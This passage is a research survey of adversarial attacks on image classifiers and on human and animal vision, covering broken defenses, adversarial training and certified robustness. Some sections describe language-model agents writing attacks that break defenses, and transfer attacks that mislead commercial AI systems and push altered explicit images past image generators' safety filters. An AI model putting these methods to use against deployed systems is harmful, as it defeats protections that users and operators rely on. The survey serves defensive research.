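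Guo and colleagues did not test whether the monkey misidentified anything. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, object that sensitive neurons do not imply sensitive perception, since a system can be robust even if its parts are not. For example, an attacker could completely change any ten clues in the averaging classifier above without much effect on the score. Guo and colleagues suggested that other neurons might correct the errors. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) has since extended this kind of control to whole populations of neurons, which is more directly relevant to their suggestion than control of single sites.

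### Images designed with robust networks

The early attacks on human perception used ordinary networks, whose weaknesses may have little in common with ours. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) designed images with adversarially trained networks instead. They recruited 119 people online, showed each image for 200 milliseconds, and offered nine labels, such as "dog", "crab" and "insect".

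With changes of size 30, measured as in the monkey experiment, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original image. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, people gave it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by guessing. Changes of the same size made using a standard network had little effect. The results hardly varied between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the brief exposure doesn't explain them. Changes still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a comparable adversarially trained network.

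These effects are much larger than those in the earlier experiments, but the real changes to the pictures may be larger too. In an image of this resolution, a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value keeps the total size of the change to at most about 12. Guo and colleagues cited work showing that above 20, an attacker can fool people just by pasting in another object. If the altered dog picture now contains a recognizable crab, someone who answers "crab" has arguably made no mistake.

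Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in a real photograph of the target, with the same limit on the size of the change, did not make people choose the target. The changes generated using networks were therefore unusually efficient at altering what people saw. This is only a partial reply, because it remains debatable whether people were deceived or simply saw something new that had been added to the image.

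The same problem can arise within the common perturbation limit of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within this limit that made a robust classifier call a house a road and the sea a mountain. People mostly agreed with the new labels, so the classifier was arguably right, but a benchmark would count these attacks as successful.

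Adversarially robust networks can still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four classifiers in the study matched individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them about 86 percent of the time.

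The four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be close to 50 percent, because whenever one of a pair agreed with a person, the other did not. The study could have found one classifier that was much more humanlike than the rest, but it didn't. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. So a robust network still gives an attacker an inaccurate stand-in for a person.

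### Attacking a brain without its gradient

No one can compute a gradient through a person's brain, so all these experiments on people used black-box attacks, designed on networks and transferred to brains. The experiments can't show how people would fare against a white-box attacker. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledged that their results were ambiguous. The brain's feedback connections, which their networks lacked, might make people more robust, or people might be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that networks without feedback can't find.

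The results so far are therefore lower limits on human vulnerability, as Gaziv and colleagues stress. Experiments using better models of the visual system have tended to find more vulnerability. In the monkey experiment, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth as the network learned to predict the neurons' responses better. There is no sign yet of where such gains would stop.

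Estimating the gradient by trial and error would be slow, because an attacker would have to alter each of an image's 150,528 pixel values in turn and observe the effect. At the 130 trials per session that Gaziv and colleagues used, one step of the attack would take over 1,150 sessions, even if one button press were enough to measure the effect of one pixel value, which it isn't.

Smaller brains may be easier to study. *FlyHack* (2026) attacks flyvis, a network based on the wiring diagram of a fly's visual system, with movies of moving stripes. Researchers used gradients computed through flyvis to find small changes to the movies that made it misjudge the direction of motion by more than 90 degrees. These changes had to be about twice as large as those needed to fool an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. A real fly might behave differently from the network.

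Human vision shows that a recognizer can resist attacks designed on other systems much better than standard networks do, but not that any recognizer can withstand a white-box attacker, who has access to its internals. Animals have rarely needed that ability, because a cuckoo or a hoverfly cannot inspect the brain it has to fool. Any attacker can inspect a network once a company releases its weights.

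Veerabadran and colleagues found images that influenced separate groups of participants in the same direction, so differences between individual brains might not offer people further protection. An attacker could develop a deception on volunteers and then use it on other people.

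## Image-classifier defenses broken by adaptive attacks

In 2013 two groups of researchers showed that small changes to an image could fool a neural network, and others soon proposed defenses. Most defenses train the network on adversarial examples, add a detector that rejects suspicious images, or try to clean each image before the network classifies it. Their designers usually reported encouraging results, but other researchers ran adaptive attacks on many of these defenses and found that some were much weaker than reported and others useless.

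Most of these tests used one of three collections of images. MNIST contains 70,000 small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color pictures in ten categories, such as trucks and airplanes, each 32 pixels square. ImageNet has larger photographs in many more categories. Classifiers are easiest to defend on MNIST and hardest to defend on ImageNet.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 no defense had made networks classify adversarial examples reliably, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, who knew everything about it, or who knew its design but not its weights.

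Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attacker who was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which monitored the network's inner layers, had caught 99 percent of the images made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent and also rejected 28 percent of ordinary images.

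Attackers who knew about the defense defeated all ten detectors of adversarial images. They could often treat "adversarial" as one more class and search for an image that the classifier and detector together would assign to an ordinary but wrong class. Against one detector for digits, this worked every time, with changes only 10 percent larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. An attacker without the detector's weights could train a copy of the defended network on different images and use it to fool the original 98 percent of the time. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only with digits.

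Some detectors had learned to recognize artifacts of particular attacks. One relied on a statistical difference between real and adversarial MNIST digits, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the border pixels. These pixels are almost always black in real images because the digits sit in the middle of the frame, and the usual attacks brightened them slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving them unchanged. CIFAR-10 images showed no such difference. Another detector measured how typical an image's representation was in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80 percent of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals, which makes them somewhat like supernormal stimuli.

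The hardest detector to defeat switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60 percent of the adversarial images. They realized that their loss function was badly scaled for the search, and the attack succeeded once they replaced it. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have concluded that this defense partly worked.

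### Defenses that hid the gradient

As step-by-step gradient attacks became the standard test, new defenses appeared that seemed to resist them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on gradient masking, which leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, were as robust as their designers had claimed.

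Some defenses masked the gradient with an operation that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most tiny changes to the pixel leave the row unchanged, and a few flip a digit. Athalye and colleagues used the real defense to compute the network's answer but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy from 50 percent to zero. The designers reported 80 percent accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced this to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone kept 47 percent, so adding the encoding made the network less robust.

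Other defenses used randomness, including one that resized each image by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. A gradient calculated for one size and position may be wrong for the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random sizes and positions. Their attack reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero, although the defense's designers had called an attack over so many possibilities "computationally impossible".

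PixelDefend cleaned each image through many small adjustments, guided by a network that had learned what ordinary pictures look like. The gradient nearly vanishes when traced back through so many steps, so Athalye and colleagues again used a simple approximation of the cleaning process, which reduced accuracy from 46 to 9 percent. They only partly broke one defense, Defense-GAN, which also tried to clean images. Their attack on it worked 45 percent of the time.

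They also listed warning signs that a defense is masking its gradient. One is that a white-box attack does worse than a black-box attack. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even when it may change an image without limit, and so could replace the whole picture. The designers of thermometer encoding had overlooked the first sign in their results. A black-box attack, which used images made to fool a different network, reduced accuracy to 67 percent, while their white-box attack reduced it only to 80 percent.

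### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and found ways around all of them. The designers acknowledged that the attacks worked in every case but one, where they did not reply.

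Many of the original adaptive tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adjusting it to the new one. Others stopped too soon. For example, one defense combined several networks trained to differ in which wrong answers they rated likely. Its designers ran ten steps of the gradient attack and reported an accuracy of 48.4 percent. Tripling the step size cut this to 26 percent, running 250 steps cut it to 10 percent, and repeated attempts cut it to 7 percent. A different kind of attack then reduced it to zero.

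Another defense assumed that adversarial examples can be detected because either random noise easily changes the network's answer or the network is unusually confident in it. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4 percent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image so that the network's raw scores resembled its scores for a real picture of something else, and so that random noise did not easily change its answer. The network misclassified every altered image, and the detector flagged none. The altered images matched real ones on the two properties that the detector measured, much as a cuckoo's egg matches its host's eggs in color and markings.

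Sometimes a defense added almost nothing to a network that was already fairly robust. Mixup Inference blends each image with others before classifying it, and its designers reported roughly 57 percent accuracy against an adaptive attack. A better attack reduced this to 43.9 percent, about the same as the 42.5 percent the network achieved without blending.

One defense for digit classifiers was reported to be more than 75 percent accurate after an attacker had changed 55 pixels. That is implausible, because changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. The new attack typically needed to change 14.8 pixels to fool the defended network, compared with about 15 for an undefended one.

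In 2018, attackers needed new techniques to estimate hidden gradients. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined using only tools that were already well known, which does not look like an escalation. Most of the thirteen did not make networks any more robust.

### How k-Winners-Take-All stopped the usual attack

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masked the gradient on purpose. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for the next. In a k-Winners-Take-All network, each layer keeps its k largest numbers and sets the others to zero:

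φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

A tiny change to the image can alter which numbers are largest, and the network's output then jumps.

A made-up example with a single pixel shows how this misleads an attacker. The pixel's value, x, is currently 0, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.03. A layer computes 3 + x and 2.98 + 2x, keeps the larger number, and sets the other to zero. The network then subtracts the second number from the first and answers correctly if the result is positive.

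At x = 0 the first number is larger, so the result is 3 + x. Its slope is +1, so an attacker following the gradient lowers x. At the limit of −0.03 the result is still 2.97, and the attack fails. But if the attacker moves x in the opposite direction, to 0.03, the two numbers are 3.03 and 3.04. The layer now keeps the second, the result is −3.04, and the network gets the answer wrong.

An attacker can find an error by comparing the results at the two ends of the range. They fall from 2.97 to −3.04 over a distance of 0.06, an average slope of about −100. Even random guessing would work one time in six, because every value of x above 0.02 produces an error.

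Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in the real network. As they gradually altered an image, the loss stayed level and then jumped, even for changes smaller than a thousandth of the range of pixel values. They therefore estimated the loss's overall slope around each image from 20,000 randomly altered copies. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, the designers had reported an accuracy of 13.1 percent for the defense alone and 50.0 percent with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these figures to zero and 0.16 percent.

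The network with both defenses did far worse than networks with adversarial training alone. If a defense also stalls the attacks used in training, the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

### A standard set of attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a program meant to make good testing less dependent on the tester's skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of the step-by-step gradient attack that adjust their own step size. The third uses the gradient to look for the smallest change that fools the network. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it works even when the gradient is useless.

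One of the gradient attacks uses a new loss function to correct a common problem, which is that rounding can leave the usual loss with no slope for the attack to follow. A network turns its raw scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, the highest score was near 0 and the others were near −200. Since e⁻²⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁸⁷, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The top class then gets a probability of exactly 1, and the slope of the usual loss becomes zero. Dividing every score by 100 would restore the slope without changing any of the network's answers.

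Croce and Hein's loss is the same whether or not anyone rescales the scores. If z_y is the score of the correct class, z′ the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the highest and third-highest scores overall, it is

L = −(z_y − z′) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

L is −200/210, or about −0.95, for scores of 0, −200 and −210, and it is the same for scores of 0, −2 and −2.1.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Of the 49 that did not use randomness, all but one had lower accuracy under attack than their designers had reported, and the exception differed by 0.03 percentage points. The gap exceeded ten points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In nine tests of randomized defenses, accuracy was always lower than reported, and by more than ten points in seven.

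The table gives examples from each re-evaluation. The figures are accuracy under attack unless marked otherwise. They are comparable only within a row, because the limits on the attacker differ between rows.

| Re-evaluation | Example | Originally reported or reproduced | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, ten detectors | Extra "adversarial" class for digits | Nearly 100% of simple attacks detected | 0% of informed attacks detected |
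| Athalye and colleagues, nine defenses | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| | PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| | Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, thirteen defenses | Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| | k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| | Networks trained to disagree | 48.4% | 0% |
| | Mixup Inference | About 57% | 43.9% |
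| Croce and Hein, more than 50 networks | Largest drop, on digits | 64.3% | 0% |
| | ME-Net, which discards and restores pixels, with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| | Most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 | 62.5% | 59.5% |

AutoAttack became a common test of robustness. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to score more than 120 networks, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). But its settings are fixed and public, so it is a static attack against any later defense. Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum test.

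In their test of k-Winners-Take-All, the attack that looks for the smallest change left the network's accuracy at 79.3 percent, while Square Attack lowered it to 20.4 percent. All four attacks together lowered it to 18.5 percent, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defense lowered it to 0.16 percent. The two teams may have tested different trained networks, although a difference this large is probably due to the attacks.

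### Breaks since 2020

Attackers have kept finding the same kinds of mistake. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarizes several recent cases. One involves diffusion purification, a defense that adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating network to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack too. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues reported that earlier tests had calculated the gradient incorrectly and had not properly accounted for the defense's randomness. With both errors corrected, the defense's robustness collapsed, even when the system took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Athalye and colleagues had described both problems in 2018.

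Talluri also describes work showing that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can mask its gradient under some training settings. Another team found a different form of masking, in which one part of the loss outweighs another and sends the search in a poor direction. The team's attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses. AutoAttack scores from before these discoveries may therefore be too high, even for networks not designed to hide their gradients.

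### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that simple algorithms break image defenses far more effectively than any person could. The two statements are compatible because they concern different parts of the work. A computer has always searched for the altered image, while a person has read the defense's paper, worked out why the search was failing, and chosen a better loss function.

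Language models can now do some of that second part. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. Each agent received a defense's description and code, and had to write a program that produced images to fool it. The strongest combination of agents broke 87 percent of the exercise-style defenses and 37 percent of the real-world ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model mentioned, broke 79 percent and 30 percent.

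The exercises were 24 defenses from a self-study course, adapted from published methods to make them easy to analyze. The real-world set came from researchers' own code and other people's reimplementations, which were often untidy and poorly documented. Some models did well only on the exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises, almost as many as Opus 4, but only 13 percent of the real-world defenses.

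The benchmark results are not conclusive about any particular defense, because the benchmark's versions of some defenses may be simplified or poorly tuned. Researchers had also already published attacks that break some of the defenses, and the models may have been trained on them. In an earlier version of the benchmark paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that giving the agents the paper describing a known attack did not significantly improve their results. The description was apparently not enough, because the agents also had to make the attack work in unfamiliar code.

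The best real-world score rose from 21 percent in that earlier version to 37 percent within months, although the later figure combines several agents. Both figures date from 2025, and agents have become much better at programming since. The 2020 view no longer holds as a general rule, since agents have broken more than a third of the real-world defenses without human help. Designers could use the same agents to test a defense before publishing it.

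### Old attacks on production systems

Most of the attacks above were white-box tests of research networks. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial systems that answer questions about images, without access to their internals. They tested six of these systems, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with several image generators. They ran the ordinary gradient attack on several public networks at once and relied on the resulting images transferring to the private ones, a combination researchers had proposed in 2016.

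The public networks turn images and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Zhang and colleagues altered each picture, usually by at most 8/255 per pixel value, until its list resembled that of a different picture or phrase. A person still saw roughly the original image, but the commercial system often described the content the attacker had chosen.

In one test, the team altered photographs of eight historical events, such as the Moon landing, to resemble the phrase "fake news", and asked six AI systems whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake 37.5 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview did so every time, and the other four systems fell in between. In another test, the team altered photographs of ten public figures so that each resembled one of the other nine. Four systems named the intended wrong person 22 to 54 percent of the time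 and failed to name the right one 84 to 96 percent of the time. Altered explicit images got past the safeguards of three image generators in 70 to 100 percent of attempts.

The other two systems, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, declined to identify people in photographs. Refusing can prevent the attack without making the system better at recognizing faces. But when the team altered a news article whose headline named its real subject, both systems named the attacker's target instead.

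Zhang and colleagues used small samples and chose the original and target images by hand. Pictures with prominent text were harder to alter successfully, and some needed changes of up to 32/255. But a real attacker could try many versions in private and publish only one that worked, so these rates may understate the risk. The team also deliberately avoided newer and stronger attack methods, and older ones still worked despite more than a decade of research on defenses.

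### How representative are the broken defenses?

The main re-evaluations mostly avoid the bias that would come from attacking only easy targets. Carlini and Wagner tested the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues tested every defense at one conference that met their criteria, including two that they could not break. Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that illustrated different ideas and left out those they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They report that they did not drop any after seeing the results.

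Croce and Hein had the largest sample, but some researchers did not answer their requests or could not supply a network or code. Their results are also less bleak than those of the other studies. Of the 49 networks without randomness, 36 lost ten points or less, and the most robust ones used some form of adversarial training. AutoAttack was not designed for any particular defense, so a tailored attack might have lowered some of these scores further.

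Most published defenses have no published attack designed for them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. While looking for material for the benchmark, they found 1,652 papers that appeared to propose defenses, so the thirty are about 2 percent. Some of the 1,652 were probably about something else, and many others were minor variants of adversarial training. Of the 211 distinct defenses with public code that remained, the team could get only 46 to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions, which makes the others hard to test.

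Publication habits may distort the record in both directions. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers do not usually consider breaking a single defense worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break many at once. Some successful attacks therefore probably go unreported. Many failed attacks probably do too, since a failure may only mean that the attacker made a mistake. A survey of published breaks cannot show how often competent attackers tried and gave up.

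*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* argues that the field rewards attacks more than defenses. An attack paper needs to show only one failure, perhaps under favorable conditions, whereas a defense has to withstand whatever reviewers and later attackers try. Together, 16 reviews of AI security cited 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defenses. Security conferences published about twice as many attack papers as defense papers, but defense papers were slightly more common at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where most of the re-tested defenses appeared.

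These counts measure what researchers write about, not how many defenses survive. They also omit companies' private work, which may include effective protections, though Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the systems they tested were not well protected against altered images.

It is also uncertain how closely these experiments resemble real attacks. Zhang and colleagues write that adversarial examples have mostly remained a theoretical curiosity. An attacker can often get the same result with a sticker on a physical object or an unusual image the system has never learned to handle, and so has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. A small, hidden change is more useful when a person will also see the image. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether a news photograph is genuine would notice if the photograph obviously showed something else.

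## Image-classifier defenses that have held up

Two kinds of defense have held up under re-evaluation. In adversarial training, a program alters images to fool a network throughout its training, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. Certified defenses come with a proof that no change to an image within a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. Both apply only to the kind and size of change their designers chose in advance, and even within those limits the classifiers still make many errors.

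### Attacking a network while it trains

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's goal as one formula:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, L the loss, x an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and E the average over all images. In the maximum, the attacker looks for the change within ε that raises the loss most. In the minimum, the defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Ordinary training lowers the loss on unaltered images instead.

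For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a loop with four steps:

1. The program takes a batch of training images and moves each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. It runs the gradient attack for seven steps of 2/255 each, trimming any change that goes beyond 8/255.
3. It computes the loss on the altered images, using their original labels, and nudges the weights to lower it.
4. It takes the next batch and attacks the updated network afresh.

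Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization, supports the third step. If the attack has found the worst change, adjusting the weights to lower the loss at that point also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice.

The method depends on an attack that finds close to the worst possible change to an image. To check this, the researchers attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended at many different altered images but with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Networks trained against a weaker, single-step attack learned to resist only the narrow set of images it produced and had no robustness to the multi-step version. Network size also mattered, because some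 small networks returned the same answer for every image.

This loop resembles a fast arms race in which the attack and the network respond to each other thousands of times. However, only the network keeps what it has learned, while the attack method stays the same throughout.

Longer training can make a classifier less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which robust accuracy on new images peaks just after the program first reduces the size of its weight changes, then falls significantly as training continues.

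### From 46 to 75 percent

The first CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8 percent under a 20-step attack with changes of up to 8/255. By 2020, the most robust network in Croce and Hein's tests had reached 59.5 percent under AutoAttack. The record rose to 70.69 and then 71.07 percent in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 73.71 percent.

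Much of the improvement came from larger networks and synthetic data. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images from image-generating networks to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Training also included a ten-step attack on every batch, which makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual.

The current leader on RobustBench scores 75.28 percent. It adds a filter, introduced by Amini and colleagues in *MeanSparse* (2024), to a network that has already had adversarial training. The network computes features from an image, and the filter replaces any value close to that feature's training-set average with the average, so an attack that shifts the value only within that range has no effect. The filter has no slope there, as in several of the broken defenses, so this gain is less certain than the earlier ones.

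The figures for adversarial training have otherwise held up well. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that BETA, an attack based on a different formulation of the problem, matched AutoAttack's results on leading networks. Some scores may still be slightly high. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues trained with TRADES, which can mask gradients under some settings.

### A predicted ceiling

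To find out whether more computation would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted formulas to the results, including

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + C,

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but C remains. With perfect synthetic images and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the formula predicts a loss of 0.53, of which 0.48 would remain however much anyone spent.

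That corresponds to a ceiling of about 90 percent robust accuracy. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips available in 2024. The study's best network used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The formulas also showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of that size reached 71.59 percent robust accuracy.

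Three of the researchers then classified the 2,629 altered test images that the team's best network had misclassified, and got about 64 percent right on average. If people would also have recognized the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling.

Using answers from the three people and the AI model GPT-4, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer matched their labels. For 39 percent of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. At 8/255, the attack therefore seems to change what about 7 percent of the test images show. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 percent.

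The agreement between the two figures near 90 percent means less than it appears to. One is an extrapolation across about nine powers of ten. The other comes from three people looking at images designed to fool a network, so it measures how many of those images people can still recognize, not how well people would resist images designed to fool them. Attacking a different network would also produce different images, some of which might mislead people more.

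### What robustness costs

Networks with adversarial training make more mistakes on ordinary images than networks trained in the usual way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the difference for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table shows the most robust network in each category. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. "Total size" is the measure Guo and colleagues used in the monkey experiment.

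| Images and limit on the change | Most robust network, unaltered images | Same network under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, total size 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

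The best ordinary networks often differ in design from the adversarially trained ones, so comparing against them exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself. Across all 98 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the average accuracy gap is 12.0 points against the best ordinary network, but 7.6 points against one of the same or a similar design. For about half of the 186 networks, Bunzel had no published accuracy for the exact design and used the figure for a related one.

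Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share t of images are attacks, and that an ordinary network gets all of these wrong. The most robust CIFAR-10 network then makes fewer mistakes overall when

75.28t + 93.6(1 − t) > 99.5(1 − t),

which requires t to be above about 7 percent. For ImageNet the threshold is about 16 percent. A defender who seldom faces attacks may therefore do better to stay vulnerable, like a host bird that tolerates foreign eggs where cuckoos are scarce. The threshold is lower if one successful attack does more harm than one ordinary mistake.

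### Certificates

A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified defenses remove that doubt for some inputs. Exhaustively checking a network's calculations can provide a certificate, but in 2019 exact methods worked only for networks of moderate size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used a method that works for networks of any size.

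Their classifier makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. A network classifies all the copies, and the most common answer wins. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winner then stays the same for every change to the image with a total size below

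R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90 percent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its average. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

This is because the noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. If 90 percent of the cloud is labeled "cat" and 10 percent "dog", the arrangement that helps an attacker most puts all the "dog" copies beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the change. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the center, a distance of 0.64. Moving the image by 0.3 leaves about 75 percent of the cloud labeled "cat", and moving it by 0.64 leaves 50 percent. With any other arrangement, the attacker would have to move the image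 at least as far to reach 50 percent.

The proof covers every change of that size and makes no assumptions about the network, so no later attack within the radius of a valid certificate can change the answer. Certificates therefore give a lower limit on robust accuracy, while attacks give only an upper limit.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a conservative lower bound, so each certificate had at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 4σ.

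More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. In 2019, the best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 was certifiably correct on 49 percent of images and got 67 percent right without an attack. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12 and 44 percent.

An attacker can still make changes larger than the certified radius. A total size of 0.64 allows a change of 163 steps out of 255 to a single pixel value, but only about three steps per value if the attacker changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image equally. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total size of 1.74, well outside the radius. A rotation or a sticker may be far larger by this measure.

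Inside the radius, attackers can also make the vote so close that the classifier declines to answer, which may be all they need. Software bugs are another possible weakness, because a faulty program may issue an invalid certificate. Talluri cites a test that found bugs in three established programs for verifying networks.

### Changes the designers did not plan for

Robustness to one kind of change often carries over poorly to others. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes attacks that may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image to any color. A network trained to resist changes of limited total size was 6.2 percent accurate against two such attacks combined. A smaller network trained on attacks of this kind was 31.9 percent accurate against them.

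Talluri also summarizes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing, even though average results had improved. In Talluri's own test of leading CIFAR-10 networks, worst-case accuracy was 23.5 percentage points below the average across attack types.

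When new kinds of attack appear, defenders can add them to the training. In later work that Talluri describes, Dai and colleagues found that a network could learn to resist new attacks while keeping much of its robustness to earlier ones. This makes a recurring cycle less likely, but the method does not guarantee protection against kinds of attack left out of the training.

A network may also learn less than its trainers hope. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks generalized to patterns with a different structure but not to patterns in new colors.

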